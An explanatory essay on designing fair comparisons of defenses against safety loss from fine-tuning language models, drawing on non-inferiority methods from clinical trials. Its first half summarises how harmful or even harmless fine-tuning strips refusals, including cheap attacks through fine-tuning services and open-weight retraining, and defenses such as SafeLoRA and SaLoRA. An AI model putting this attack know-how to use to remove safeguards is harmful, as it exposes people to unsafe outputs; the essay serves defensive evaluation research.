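# Designing fair comparisons of defenses against safety loss during fine-tuning

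## Safety loss during fine-tuning and the defenses against it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset, to make it better at one task or give it a particular style. For example, a company might fine-tune a general-purpose model on its own customer letters. Most public chat models have already gone through safety alignment, in which the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Safety loss is the resulting increase in harmful or compliant answers to harmful requests.

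Methods meant to prevent or repair this loss are called defenses. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) list nearly forty in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey they have since updated. The published results don't show which works best, because the papers test against different competing defenses and use different data and measures. A fair comparison would need the kind of planning that goes into a trial of two drugs, and it has to start with what a defense should prevent and for whom.

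### Fine-tuning and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps that make those answers more probable. With θ for the original weights, uᵢ for the i-th prompt and aᵢ for its answer, training looks for a change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

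This sum has no separate term for safety, so unless the training examples include refusals, it doesn't penalize a change that makes the model better at writing summaries but worse at refusing harmful requests.

Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, takes a great deal of memory. A common alternative that needs less is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins.

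The pair of thin matrices forms an adapter. Whoever runs the training chooses the adapter's rank, which of the model's matrices get one, the learning rate (the size of each step), and the number of epochs (passes through the data). Some people adapt only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, which determine how much each earlier word matters for predicting the next one. Others adapt every linear layer. All of these choices can affect how much safety the model loses.

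### How models lose safety

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that ordinary instruction datasets weakened the refusals of both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though less than harmful data did. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. These figures are averages over two seeds, which is too few to give a good estimate of chance variation.

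The first of those jumps probably overstates the danger to a careful user. The same full fine-tuning cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and someone who checked the model would likely have discarded it. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying because MMLU fell only to 65.3%, so the model would have looked fine. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports milder results for four small models trained with LoRA on harmless datasets. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epochs and then fell, and the two 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started. Harmless data can do serious damage, but how much depends heavily on the model and the training settings.

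When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains and hosts the model. The customer never has access to the weights. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Huang and colleagues use p for the harmful share of the uploaded data, so p = 0 is the harmless case above. Customers may include harmful examples as an attack or by accident, through careless collection. Providers now filter uploads, but the filters make mistakes. One moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested let through 7.71% of the harmful examples and rejected 3.64% of the harmless ones.

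Customers can't detect the safety loss from performance on their own task either. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The model failed to refuse 45.45% of harmful requests, compared with 9.70% after training on harmless data alone. Its summaries scored slightly higher on word overlap, at 50.66% compared with 49.57%.

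Anyone can download open weights and fine-tune the model without the provider's involvement. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules and filters on inputs and outputs cannot be enforced once a user has the model. A person who wants to remove the refusals chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and can start again from a clean copy after every failure.

It is still unsettled why so little fine-tuning is enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the original model's internal activations to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe replies. After LoRA fine-tuning, the classifiers lost more than 10% of their accuracy at each layer, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning alters the features that trigger a refusal. Guo and colleagues hold that the safety knowledge stays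 in the model and fine-tuning only disrupts how it reaches the output. They found that after fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of answered harmful requests back to 0%. The findings conflict less than the conclusions do, because a classifier trained on the original activations would also fail if fine-tuning had shifted those activations without erasing them.

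### Where defenses act, and who can use them

Researchers usually sort defenses by when they act. Some change the way the developer aligns the model in the first place. Vaccine, an early example, trains the model to keep giving safe answers while a disturbance of limited size pushes its internal activations in the most damaging direction. Only the developer can do this, before release. (Huang and colleagues add a still earlier stage, filtering harmful text out of the data for pre-training.)

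Other defenses change the fine-tuning itself. SaLoRA (Li et al.) passes each adapter's output through a fixed matrix that removes the directions most prominent in the model's activations on harmful prompts. Whoever runs the training can apply it, whether a provider or a user with a local copy of the weights.

The remaining defenses repair the model after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA (Hsu et al.) subtracts the unaligned base model's weights from the aligned chat model's and takes the difference to represent safety. It then projects the fine-tuning updates onto this difference in the layers where they deviate from it most. Anyone with the finished weights and the base model can do this without more training or data. *CSULoRA* (2026) lists seven earlier approaches to keeping LoRA safe and adds one that shrinks suspect parts of an update instead of deleting them.

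A provider can apply defenses at all three stages, since it controls everything except the customer's data. Open weights are much harder to protect because an attacker will skip any training or repair step meant to preserve safety, leaving only the defenses the developer built in before release. Defenses applied during or after training may still be very useful to well-meaning users of the same weights.

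### Harmful score and utility

Every comparison of defenses needs at least two quantities. The harmful score is the share of test requests that a judge, usually another language model, marks as answered harmfully:

harmful score = (answers judged harmful) / (harmful requests put to the model).

A lower score means a safer model. Papers also call this metric attack success rate or harmfulness rate, and some report a mean rating from 1 to 5 instead. Utility is how well the model performs on the task it was fine-tuned for, or on general tasks. Papers measure it by the share of correct final answers for school mathematics, and often by a grade from GPT-4 for open-ended conversation.

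A defense can do well on the harmful score alone by preventing the model from learning, because a model that learns nothing stays as safe as it was. Li and colleagues note that setting SaLoRA's safety matrix to zero would solve their optimisation problem perfectly but make the adapters useless, so they restrict the matrix to rule this out. Real defenses can also block part of the learning. In one test by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the safest SafeLoRA version of a model kept about a sixth of the accuracy gain that ordinary LoRA had achieved.

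A safety judge can mistake a broken model's replies for harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. The model then answered harmful requests with single letters too, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these replies as unsafe. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would have made the same mistake, because a single letter contains none.

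A broken model can also be scored as safe. Huang and colleagues describe "collapse trap" defenses, which prepare a model so that harmful fine-tuning destroys its general abilities and leaves it answering every question with an error message. A judge that checks only for harmful content would find none. A developer of open weights may want this outcome, but a customer whose data accidentally contained a few bad examples would be left with a ruined model. Measuring task accuracy would reveal the damage, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring how coherent the answers to the safety questions are.

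### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Papers on defenses address both whether an ordinary user loses a model's safety by accident during fine-tuning and whether anyone can remove it on purpose. These two questions need different evidence, although the papers often present similar-looking tables for both.

Let H(c) be the harmful score after fine-tuning with configuration c, which includes settings such as the data, learning rate and number of steps. An average-case claim concerns the mean of H(c) over the configurations that ordinary users choose. A worst-case claim concerns the highest H(c) that anyone can reach within a stated attack budget, meaning the number and range of configurations tried against the model. Suppose a defended model scores 2% in nine configurations and 90% in a tenth, while the undefended model scores 30% in all ten. The defense lowers the mean from 30% to 10.8%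 but raises the maximum from 30% to 90%. It would help most users but wouldn't stop an attacker, who needs only the tenth configuration.

Claims about average behavior therefore require a sensible sample of ordinary use, while worst-case claims require a hard search for failures. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) makes a worst-case claim about safeguards built to survive deliberate retraining, and its conclusion limits that claim to the attacks considered in the paper. This limit is unavoidable because a search that finds no failures covers only the attacks that were tried.

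SaLoRA's fine-tuning tests used harmless datasets, so they cover the average case. Hsu and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA after training on purely harmful examples. This is a worst case only for a provider's service, because an attacker with the weights would never run SafeLoRA's repair.

### SafeLoRA and SaLoRA side by side

These two methods show how little we can conclude from published numbers. Both papers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, but almost everything else differed.

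| | SafeLoRA, tested by Hsu and colleagues | SaLoRA, tested by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted layers | query and value matrices | not named |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 and 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Epochs | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful questions | 11 categories, from Qi and colleagues | 30% of AdvBench |
| Judge | refusal phrases; GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 5 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Harmful score, undefended | 86.67% (refusal phrases) | 23.7% and 31.7% |
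| Harmful score, defended | 6.67% (refusal phrases) | 3.5% and 4.4% |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who pointed out the mismatch, list the adapted layers as one of the differences. That difference may be smaller than it looks, because Li and colleagues report 16.8 million trainable parameters at rank 32, the same number that adapters on two attention matrices per layer of this model would have. The other differences are clear from the two papers.

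In the bottom row, SaLoRA has the lower score, 3.5% against SafeLoRA's 6.67%. But the undefended model scored 86.67% in SafeLoRA's paper and only 23.7% in SaLoRA's. Measured as a share of the harm removed, SafeLoRA does better, with a 92% cut against SaLoRA's 85% at rank 16. Neither ranking is reliable. Part of the gap between the undefended scores must come from the judges, since a check for refusal phrases counts every answer without one as a successful attack, however mild its content. GPT-4 gave the answers behind the 86.67% an average of only 2.25 out of 5. It is impossible to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the questions, the rank or the five epochs, because all of them changed at once.

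Li and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, ran SafeLoRA in their own set-up, which is far better than copying a number from another paper. SafeLoRA had removed 92% of the harm in its inventors' tests. In this set-up it removed about a third at rank 16 and about half at rank 32, leaving harmful scores of 15.7% and 14.5%. Li and colleagues used a single similarity threshold, 0.35, to decide which layers to project, and they criticise SafeLoRA for depending on such settings. Hsu and colleagues had found that the right share of layers to project varies with the model, from about 11% for Llama-2 to 35% for Llama-3. The weaker result could mean that SafeLoRA is fragile, or that it was not tuned enough.

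Huang and colleagues declined to say which type of defense works best against which type of attack, because the papers test defenses against different attacks and on different datasets. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also say that methods are hard to compare fairly because they lack common experimental set-ups.

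## How clinical trials show that one treatment is not worse than another

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company develops a new drug for a disease that already has an effective treatment. The new drug may be cheaper or easier to take, so it doesn't have to work better than the existing treatment, but it shouldn't be much less effective. Proving this is harder than proving that a drug beats a placebo, because a badly run trial tends to make two treatments look alike.

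Two documents set out most of the current rules. The US Food and Drug Administration gives its advice in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which it still listed as final in March 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft that would replace two older European texts. Public consultation on it closed on 31 May 2026, and the agency still listed it as a draft in August.

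### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A trial measures outcomes in a limited number of patients, so its estimate of the difference between two treatments is uncertain. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of trials. Write T for the average outcome on the new treatment and C for the average on the active comparator, the existing treatment, with higher outcomes being better. Researchers also choose a margin Δ before they see the data. The conclusion then depends on where the interval for T − C lies:

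- Superiority: the whole interval lies above 0.
- Non-inferiority: the whole interval lies above −Δ.
- Equivalence: the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

Each rule limits the risk of a false positive to 2.5%. If lower outcomes are better, as with the harmful score, the signs flip. The same approach works for side effects, where a company may have to show that its drug doesn't raise a risk by more than an acceptable amount.

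With a margin of 4 points, five possible results lead to these conclusions:

| 95% interval for T − C | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | yes | yes | no |
| −1 to 11 | no | yes | no |
| −3 to 2 | no | yes | yes |
| −3 to −1 | no | yes | yes |
| −9 to 7 | no | no | no |

"No significant difference" means only that the interval contains zero. The intervals −1 to 11, −3 to 2 and −9 to 7 all contain zero, but each leads to a different conclusion. A very small trial might produce the last one, which is compatible with a loss of more than twice the margin, so the new treatment could be much worse. If a lack of significance counted as proof that two treatments are equally good, that proof would be easiest to get by testing very few people.

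With an interval from −3 to −1, the new treatment is both significantly worse than the comparator and non-inferior to it, because the loss is real but smaller than the 4-point margin. Schumi and Wittes (2011) give a similar example in *Through the looking glass* and point out that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior". Readers therefore learn little from a claim of non-inferiority unless they also know the margin.

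Ruling out a small loss takes many patients. Schumi and Wittes consider a trial with a margin of 5 percentage points and a comparator that works in 50% of patients. If the new treatment is exactly as good, the trial needs about 2,100 patients per group for a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin would raise it to about 8,400. With the original margin, about 1,000 patients per group are enough if the new treatment actually works in 52.5% of patients.

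### Setting the margin

Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, so the margin has to be based on the comparator's effect in earlier trials. If the comparator scores 10 points better than placebo, a new treatment that falls 10 points short of the comparator may have no effect. The FDA uses M1 for the comparator's entire effect over placebo, which is the largest margin that could make sense. M2 is the largest loss that doctors would find acceptable, and it is usually much smaller than M1. Ruling out a loss of M1 shows that the new treatment has some effect, but a trial must rule out a loss of M2 to show that the treatment keeps enough of the comparator's effect to be worth using.

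In the fixed-margin method, researchers begin by pooling the randomized trials that tested the comparator against placebo. In the European Medicines Agency's worked example, those trials give an average benefit of 13 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. The researchers take the cautious end of the interval, 10, as M1. They then decide that a new treatment must preserve at least 60% of the benefit, so that

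M2 = (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4.

Finally, they run the new trial and check whether the whole interval for T − C lies above −4. In the example, the new treatment is 5 points ahead of the comparator, with an interval from −1 to 11, so it passes. Statisticians also call this the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% interval from the old trials and another from the new one.

The 60% is a minimum only if the comparator's true benefit in the new trial is at least 10 points. A loss of 4 points leaves 60% of a 10-point benefit and about 69% of a 13-point benefit.

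The FDA's guidance includes the example of ximelagatran, a drug for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The SPORTIF V trial compared it with warfarin, the standard treatment. In six earlier trials combined, the risk on warfarin was 0.361 times the risk on placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. At the cautious end of that interval, going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1/0.527 = 1.898, which became M1. Preserving half of the benefit on a logarithmic scale gave an M2 of √1.898 = 1.378.

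Patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of those on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, so the two drugs did not differ significantly. But it also extends past both margins, so the trial failed to show even that ximelagatran was better than a placebo.

The synthesis method does without a fixed margin and combines the old and new data in a single estimate. If P is the average outcome on placebo, the new treatment's benefit is

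T − P = (T − C) + (C − P),

where T − C comes from the new trial and C − P from the old ones. In the European example this is 5 + 13 = 18 points. The two methods differ in how they combine the standard errors, which measure chance variation and equal 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones. The synthesis method uses √(3.06² + 1.53²) = 3.42, the usual formula for two independent estimates. The fixed-margin method in effect adds them to get 4.59. As a result, the interval for the benefit over placebo runs from 11.3 to 24.7 with synthesis and from 9.0 to 27.0 with a fixed margin.

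To test whether the new treatment preserves 60% of the comparator's effect, the synthesis method checks whether (T − C) + 0.4 × (C − P) is above zero. Here it equals 10.2, with an interval from 4.1 to 16.3, so the treatment passes again. The choice of method matters more in close cases. With the same standard errors, a new treatment would have to come out at least 2.0 points ahead of the comparator to pass with the fixed margin, but only 0.9 points ahead with synthesis. (It has to come out ahead at all because the trial in the example is so small.)

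The fixed-margin method's extra caution is useful when the old data are out of date. Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025) explain in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* that the traditional synthesis method controls false positives only if the comparator works as well as it did in the past. The fixed-margin method can tolerate some decline.

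### Assay sensitivity and the constancy assumption

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments if there is one. A trial that shows one drug is superior to another must have had this ability. But if two drugs performed alike, either both worked or neither did. Since 1985, US regulations have required companies that rely on such a finding to explain why the drugs should count as effective in that study.

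Six large trials compared aspirin with placebo to see whether it prevented deaths after heart attacks. The death rate was lower with aspirin in five of them, but in the largest, with more than 4,500 patients, 10.9% died on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. The pooled relative risk was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, so aspirin might have had no effect. The FDA concluded that aspirin couldn't serve as the comparator for a new drug's effect on mortality, since a drug that performed as well as aspirin might be no better than placebo.

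Without a placebo group, researchers have to assume that the comparator's effect is about the same as in earlier trials, which is called the constancy assumption. It can fail if other treatments have improved, the patients are different, or doctors now measure the outcome differently. SafeLoRA's results look like a failure of constancy, because it removed much less of the harm in a rival group's set-up than in the original paper's tests. A new defense that matched SafeLoRA in the rival set-up would therefore have matched a much weaker defense than the one the original paper reported.

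Whether an effect stays constant can also depend on how researchers express it. The FDA gives the example of a drug that cuts the failure rate by a quarter in every trial. If 80% of patients fail on placebo, 60% fail on the drug, a difference of 20 points. If 20% fail on placebo, 15% fail on the drug, a difference of only 5 points. Researchers who used the 20-point difference as the margin for the second group could accept a new drug with a failure rate of almost 35%, far worse than the 20% on placebo.

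Past trials showed that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, reduced mortality by at least 2.1 percentage points. The FDA allowed a new drug of this type, reteplase, to lose at most half of this benefit, or 1.05 points, compared with streptokinase, and approved it after a trial ruled out a larger loss. But mortality among untreated patients was falling over time, so even a drug with the same relative benefit would prevent fewer deaths. For later drugs of this type, the FDA used relative risks instead.

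The European Medicines Agency expects companies to look for signs that constancy has failed by comparing the new trial with earlier trials of the comparator. They should compare the comparator's results, the mix of patients, the amount of missing data and the departures from protocol. If the comparator performed differently than the company assumed, the margin may no longer be valid.

### Why careless trials favor non-inferiority

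Mistakes in a superiority trial usually make the treatments look more alike, which hurts the company running it because it hopes to find a difference. In a non-inferiority trial, the same effect helps the company. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial with randomization so faulty that half the patients in each group get the new treatment and half get the old one. The two groups would then do equally well no matter how bad the new treatment was.

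Smaller errors can also change a trial's conclusion. Suppose the new treatment is truly 6 points worse than the comparator and the margin is 4 points. If 20% of the patients in each group take the other group's treatment by mistake, the expected difference shrinks to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points. A large enough trial would then lead to the wrong conclusion that the new treatment is non-inferior.

Poor measurement and patient dropout can cause the same bias. Random errors also widen the confidence interval, which makes non-inferiority harder to show. A company can make up for the wider interval by recruiting more patients, but that won't remove the bias. If the new treatment is truly better, the bias hides part of its advantage and makes the test stricter. The European Medicines Agency still tells companies to plan mainly for the case where the new treatment is worse, because a false finding is more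 likely then.

Regulators used to address carelessly run trials partly by asking for two analyses, one of everyone in the trial and one of only the patients who had followed the protocol. Lynggaard (2024) explains that people thought leaving out protocol violations made real differences easier to detect. Schumi and Wittes objected to relying on the second analysis and argued that trials should be run properly instead. The European draft is now closer to their view, in that companies should include all randomized patients in most cases and avoid analyzing only protocol-followers by default.

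### Biocreep

Losses can also build up over a series of well-run trials, a problem that statisticians call biocreep. Suppose drug A is 10 points better than placebo and regulators accept a margin of 4. Drug B is truly 3 points worse than A, and a large trial correctly finds it non-inferior. B then becomes the comparator for drug C, which is 3 points worse than B, and the same happens with D and E, each compared with the drug before it and each 3 points worse.

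| Drug | Comparator | True loss against comparator | True benefit over placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | placebo | none | 10 |
| B | A | 3 | 7 |
| C | B | 3 | 4 |
| D | C | 3 | 1 |
| E | D | 3 | −2 |

Drug E is worse than placebo, even though the conclusion of every trial was correct for the two drugs it compared. Recalculating the margin for each trial would slow the decline but not stop it. If each new drug kept 60% of the previous one's benefit, B would have 60% of A's benefit, C would have 36% and D about 22%.

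Testing every new drug against A would solve the problem, because C is 6 points worse than A and would fail. When a company wants to show that its drug is nearly as good as existing treatment, the European Medicines Agency says the company should usually compare it with the best treatment available.

### The three-arm trial

Researchers can avoid many of these assumptions by randomly assigning patients to the new treatment, the existing treatment or a placebo. They can then compare the new treatment directly with the other two and check whether the existing treatment worked in the trial. If the existing treatment did no better than placebo, similar results from the new treatment are not evidence that the new one works.

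The European Medicines Agency considers a trial that also includes a placebo group scientifically ideal, but this design is often unethical. Doctors shouldn't give patients a placebo when an existing drug would prevent death or permanent injury. The agency allows exceptions when the illness is brief or progresses slowly, since patients can switch to a real treatment before they suffer lasting harm. It also says a placebo group may be necessary when the comparator's effect varies so much that any margin would be hard to justify.

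Researchers who test defenses don't have this ethical problem. They can fine-tune an undefended copy of the same model on the same data and measure how much harm the comparator prevents, instead of inferring it from an earlier paper. They would still have to decide how large a loss to accept.

### Estimands and intercurrent events

Two trials of the same drugs can estimate different quantities. An estimand is an exact statement of the quantity a trial estimates. It has five parts: the patients, the treatments, the outcome, the way of summarizing the outcome, and the handling of intercurrent events. Intercurrent events occur after treatment begins and affect the outcome or its meaning, such as a patient stopping the drug or also taking another.

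Suppose a trial compares two painkillers and lets patients take extra tablets when the pain gets bad. With a treatment policy strategy, researchers use all patients' pain scores, whether or not they took extra tablets. With a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what the scores would have been without the extra tablets. With a composite strategy, they count the need for extra tablets as a treatment failure.

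If the new painkiller is weaker, patients may take more extra tablets and report the same pain scores as patients on the other drug. A treatment policy analysis would then make the two drugs look equally good. That may be the right answer for a doctor who always offers extra tablets, but it doesn't show that the new painkiller is as strong. The European Medicines Agency warns that extra medication can hide important differences, and it rules out the treatment policy strategy for patients who switch from one of the trial's drugs to the other.

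EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, had asked whether companies would need two estimands for one outcome. Under the draft, most trials should have one primary estimand, with supplementary ones for other important questions.

Tests of defenses involve similar choices. Researchers could count the fine-tuned Qwen model that answered harmful requests with single letters as unsafe, as safe or as a failed run. Different choices will lead to different harmful scores for the same model.

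### Margins that suit the sponsor

A trial is more likely to succeed with a wide margin, so companies have good reason to want one. Schumi and Wittes describe investigators who work out how large a trial they can afford and then justify the margin afterwards. The European Medicines Agency rejects this practice. If no trial of a realistic size could rule out an important loss, the agency wants the company to acknowledge that it can't show non-inferiority to the expected standard.

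The agency also strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the results are known, because it is hard to prove that the results didn't influence the choice. For example, a company whose trial fails to show superiority may want to claim it was testing for non-inferiority. But it probably never set a suitable margin, and its trial may not have been run carefully enough to show non-inferiority. Registering the plan publicly before the trial makes such a switch easier to spot.

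Companies may also argue for a wider margin because they expect the new drug to have fewer side effects or be easier to take. The European Medicines Agency accepts that such benefits can outweigh a modest loss of efficacy, but only after the company has demonstrated them. It suggests that the company first show that the drug beats placebo and then test whether it is superior on the other benefit.

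The FDA is more flexible. It lists better tolerability and other advantages among the reasons for choosing a wider margin. It also says that companies often preserve 50% of the comparator's effect partly because preserving 60% or more would make trials impractically large. The two regulators differ on several other points:

| | FDA | European Medicines Agency (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Results close to the margin | may accept 48% preserved instead of 50% | calls for closer checks of assay sensitivity and constancy |
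| Synthesis method | acceptable for M2; prefers a fixed margin for M1 | possibly acceptable for showing an effect over placebo; unsuitable for a margin based on clinical judgment |
| Testing for superiority after non-inferiority | no correction needed with one main outcome and one dose | companies must plan it in advance and control false positives |
| Changing the trial's size midway, without seeing results by group | may be important if outcome events are rarer than expected | companies should avoid it unless special methods control false positives |

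The FDA's handling of Xeloda, a drug for bowel cancer, shows how flexible the agency can be. The company had to show that Xeloda preserved half of the standard treatment's survival benefit, and only one of its two trials did. Reviewers calculated that one trial ruled out a loss of more than 39% of the benefit, while the other ruled out only a loss of more than 90%. The FDA relaxed the criterion because there were two trials. It also pointed out that more tumors had responded to Xeloda and that the drug was chemically very similar to part of the standard treatment.

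This kind of judgment is easier to justify when an outside regulator with access to the data makes it. The inventors of a defense usually set their own standards, so the stricter European rules are a better model for them.

### Objections to preserving a fraction of the effect

Requiring a new treatment to preserve a fixed fraction of the comparator's effect can be too lenient when the comparator works very well. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases. A new oral vaccine that preserved half of this effect would prevent only 48%, and few people would want it even if it spared children an injection. The European Medicines Agency likewise says that a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable, so companies have to consider what the loss would mean for patients.

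The same rule can also exclude useful treatments. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues discuss cabotegravir, a long-acting injection that prevents an estimated 92.8% of HIV infections among women in sub-Saharan Africa. To preserve half of that effect on a logarithmic scale, a new drug would have to prevent at least 73.2% of infections. Earlier placebo-controlled trials of HIV prevention had set the minimum at 30%. A cheap pill that prevented 60% of infections would fail the test, even though it could help many women who can't get the injection.

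Olivas-Martinez and colleagues favor an "inferred efficacy" criterion for such cases. Under this criterion, the new drug passes if it would have met the 30% minimum had the trial included a placebo group, which amounts to preserving only 13.6% of cabotegravir's effect. This makes sense where many people have no protection. It would be a poor standard for a woman who already gets the injection, since a drug that only just met the minimum would leave her with nearly ten times the risk of infection. Even the 50% rule would allow almost four times the risk.

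Another objection is that any choice of fraction is arbitrary. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice subjective and probably often poorly understood. It also objected that the requirement depended on the type of trial, and said it should depend on whether an effective therapy exists. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that drug companies had also found M2 too vague, and that the FDA kept its definition.

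The FDA answers part of this criticism in its final guidance. Companies usually leave out the placebo group because it would be unethical to withhold an effective drug. For the same reason, the FDA argues, a new drug shouldn't lose most of that drug's effect. Some critics also said that M2 required new drugs to match existing ones, which US law doesn't require. In response, the FDA cited a 1995 government policy requiring a new therapy to be as effective as approved ones if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm or is dangerously contagious. The European Medicines Agency adds that preserving part of the effect protects against errors in the constancy assumption.

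These are good reasons for making M2 smaller than M1, but they don't explain why the fraction should be 50% rather than 40% or 80%. The FDA advises against automatically halving M1 to allow for uncertainty. A margin is easier to judge when researchers state the largest loss they would accept in concrete terms. For a defense, this could be the number of additional harmful answers per hundred requests.

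## Fixing endpoints in advance, in medicine and in machine learning

A margin restrains researchers only if they chose it before seeing the results. The same is true of the endpoint, the outcome they use to judge a study. Suppose a defense does nothing, and its inventors test it on ten sets of harmful questions whose results vary independently. Each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With twenty sets it is about 40%. If the inventors publish only the lucky result, readers can't tell whether they had planned to use that set from the start.

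Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering their trials in public. Few machine-learning researchers do anything similar, and there are reasonable doubts about how well it would work for them.

### What a trial registration records

Investigators register a trial in a public database that records the date of every entry. The American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew out of a 1997 law. Investigators must list the study's purpose, design, locations and eligibility rules, along with its primary and secondary outcomes, or endpoints. The primary endpoint determines whether the treatment succeeded, and the secondary ones add detail. Investigators can edit the entry later, but the old versions stay available, so anyone can see the plan as it stood when the trial began.

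The plan should also specify when investigators will measure each outcome. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes a hepatitis C trial whose investigators had planned to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The published article instead gave the figure for week four of the 12-week treatment. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* insisted that the two were the same, but a patient can have no detectable virus during treatment and relapse after it ends.

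Registration mainly guards against outcome switching, the undeclared reporting of endpoints other than the registered ones. For example, investigators who planned to count deaths might find no difference and report chest pain instead. Investigators may change endpoints, and may have good reasons to do so during a trial that lasts years, but they must declare the change. Registration does not prevent a badly chosen endpoint or faulty randomization. It also leaves much of the analysis open, such as how to handle data from patients who drop out, which investigators need to settle in a full protocol and a statistical analysis plan.

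### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. A trial counted as large if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year. They found 55, recalculated the relative risk in each, and grouped them by year of publication.

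| | Before 2000 | 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Report named a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials with a significant benefit fell from 57% to 8% (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose an outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials could have looked like successes, which isn't far below the earlier rate.

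This is good evidence that being free to choose the endpoint can greatly affect a trial's result. It is weaker evidence that registration caused the drop, because much else changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish cause. They found little support for some of the other explanations. Investigators used placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials), so tougher comparators don't explain the result. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

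Their tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Many must have been under way before anyone could register them, so registration before publication did not always mean registration before the trial began.

The endpoints also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials had heart attacks, strokes, deaths or similar events as their primary outcome. Such events are usually harder to change with treatment. But this can't fully explain the drop in successes, because among the trials that counted such events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

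In cancer research, however, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs favored the new drug as often as unregistered trials did, even after the researchers adjusted for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. One explanation they suggest is that investigators registered trials early when they expected good results. If so, the comparison has its own selection problem, and the effect of registration on published results remains uncertain.

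### Checking published trials against their plans

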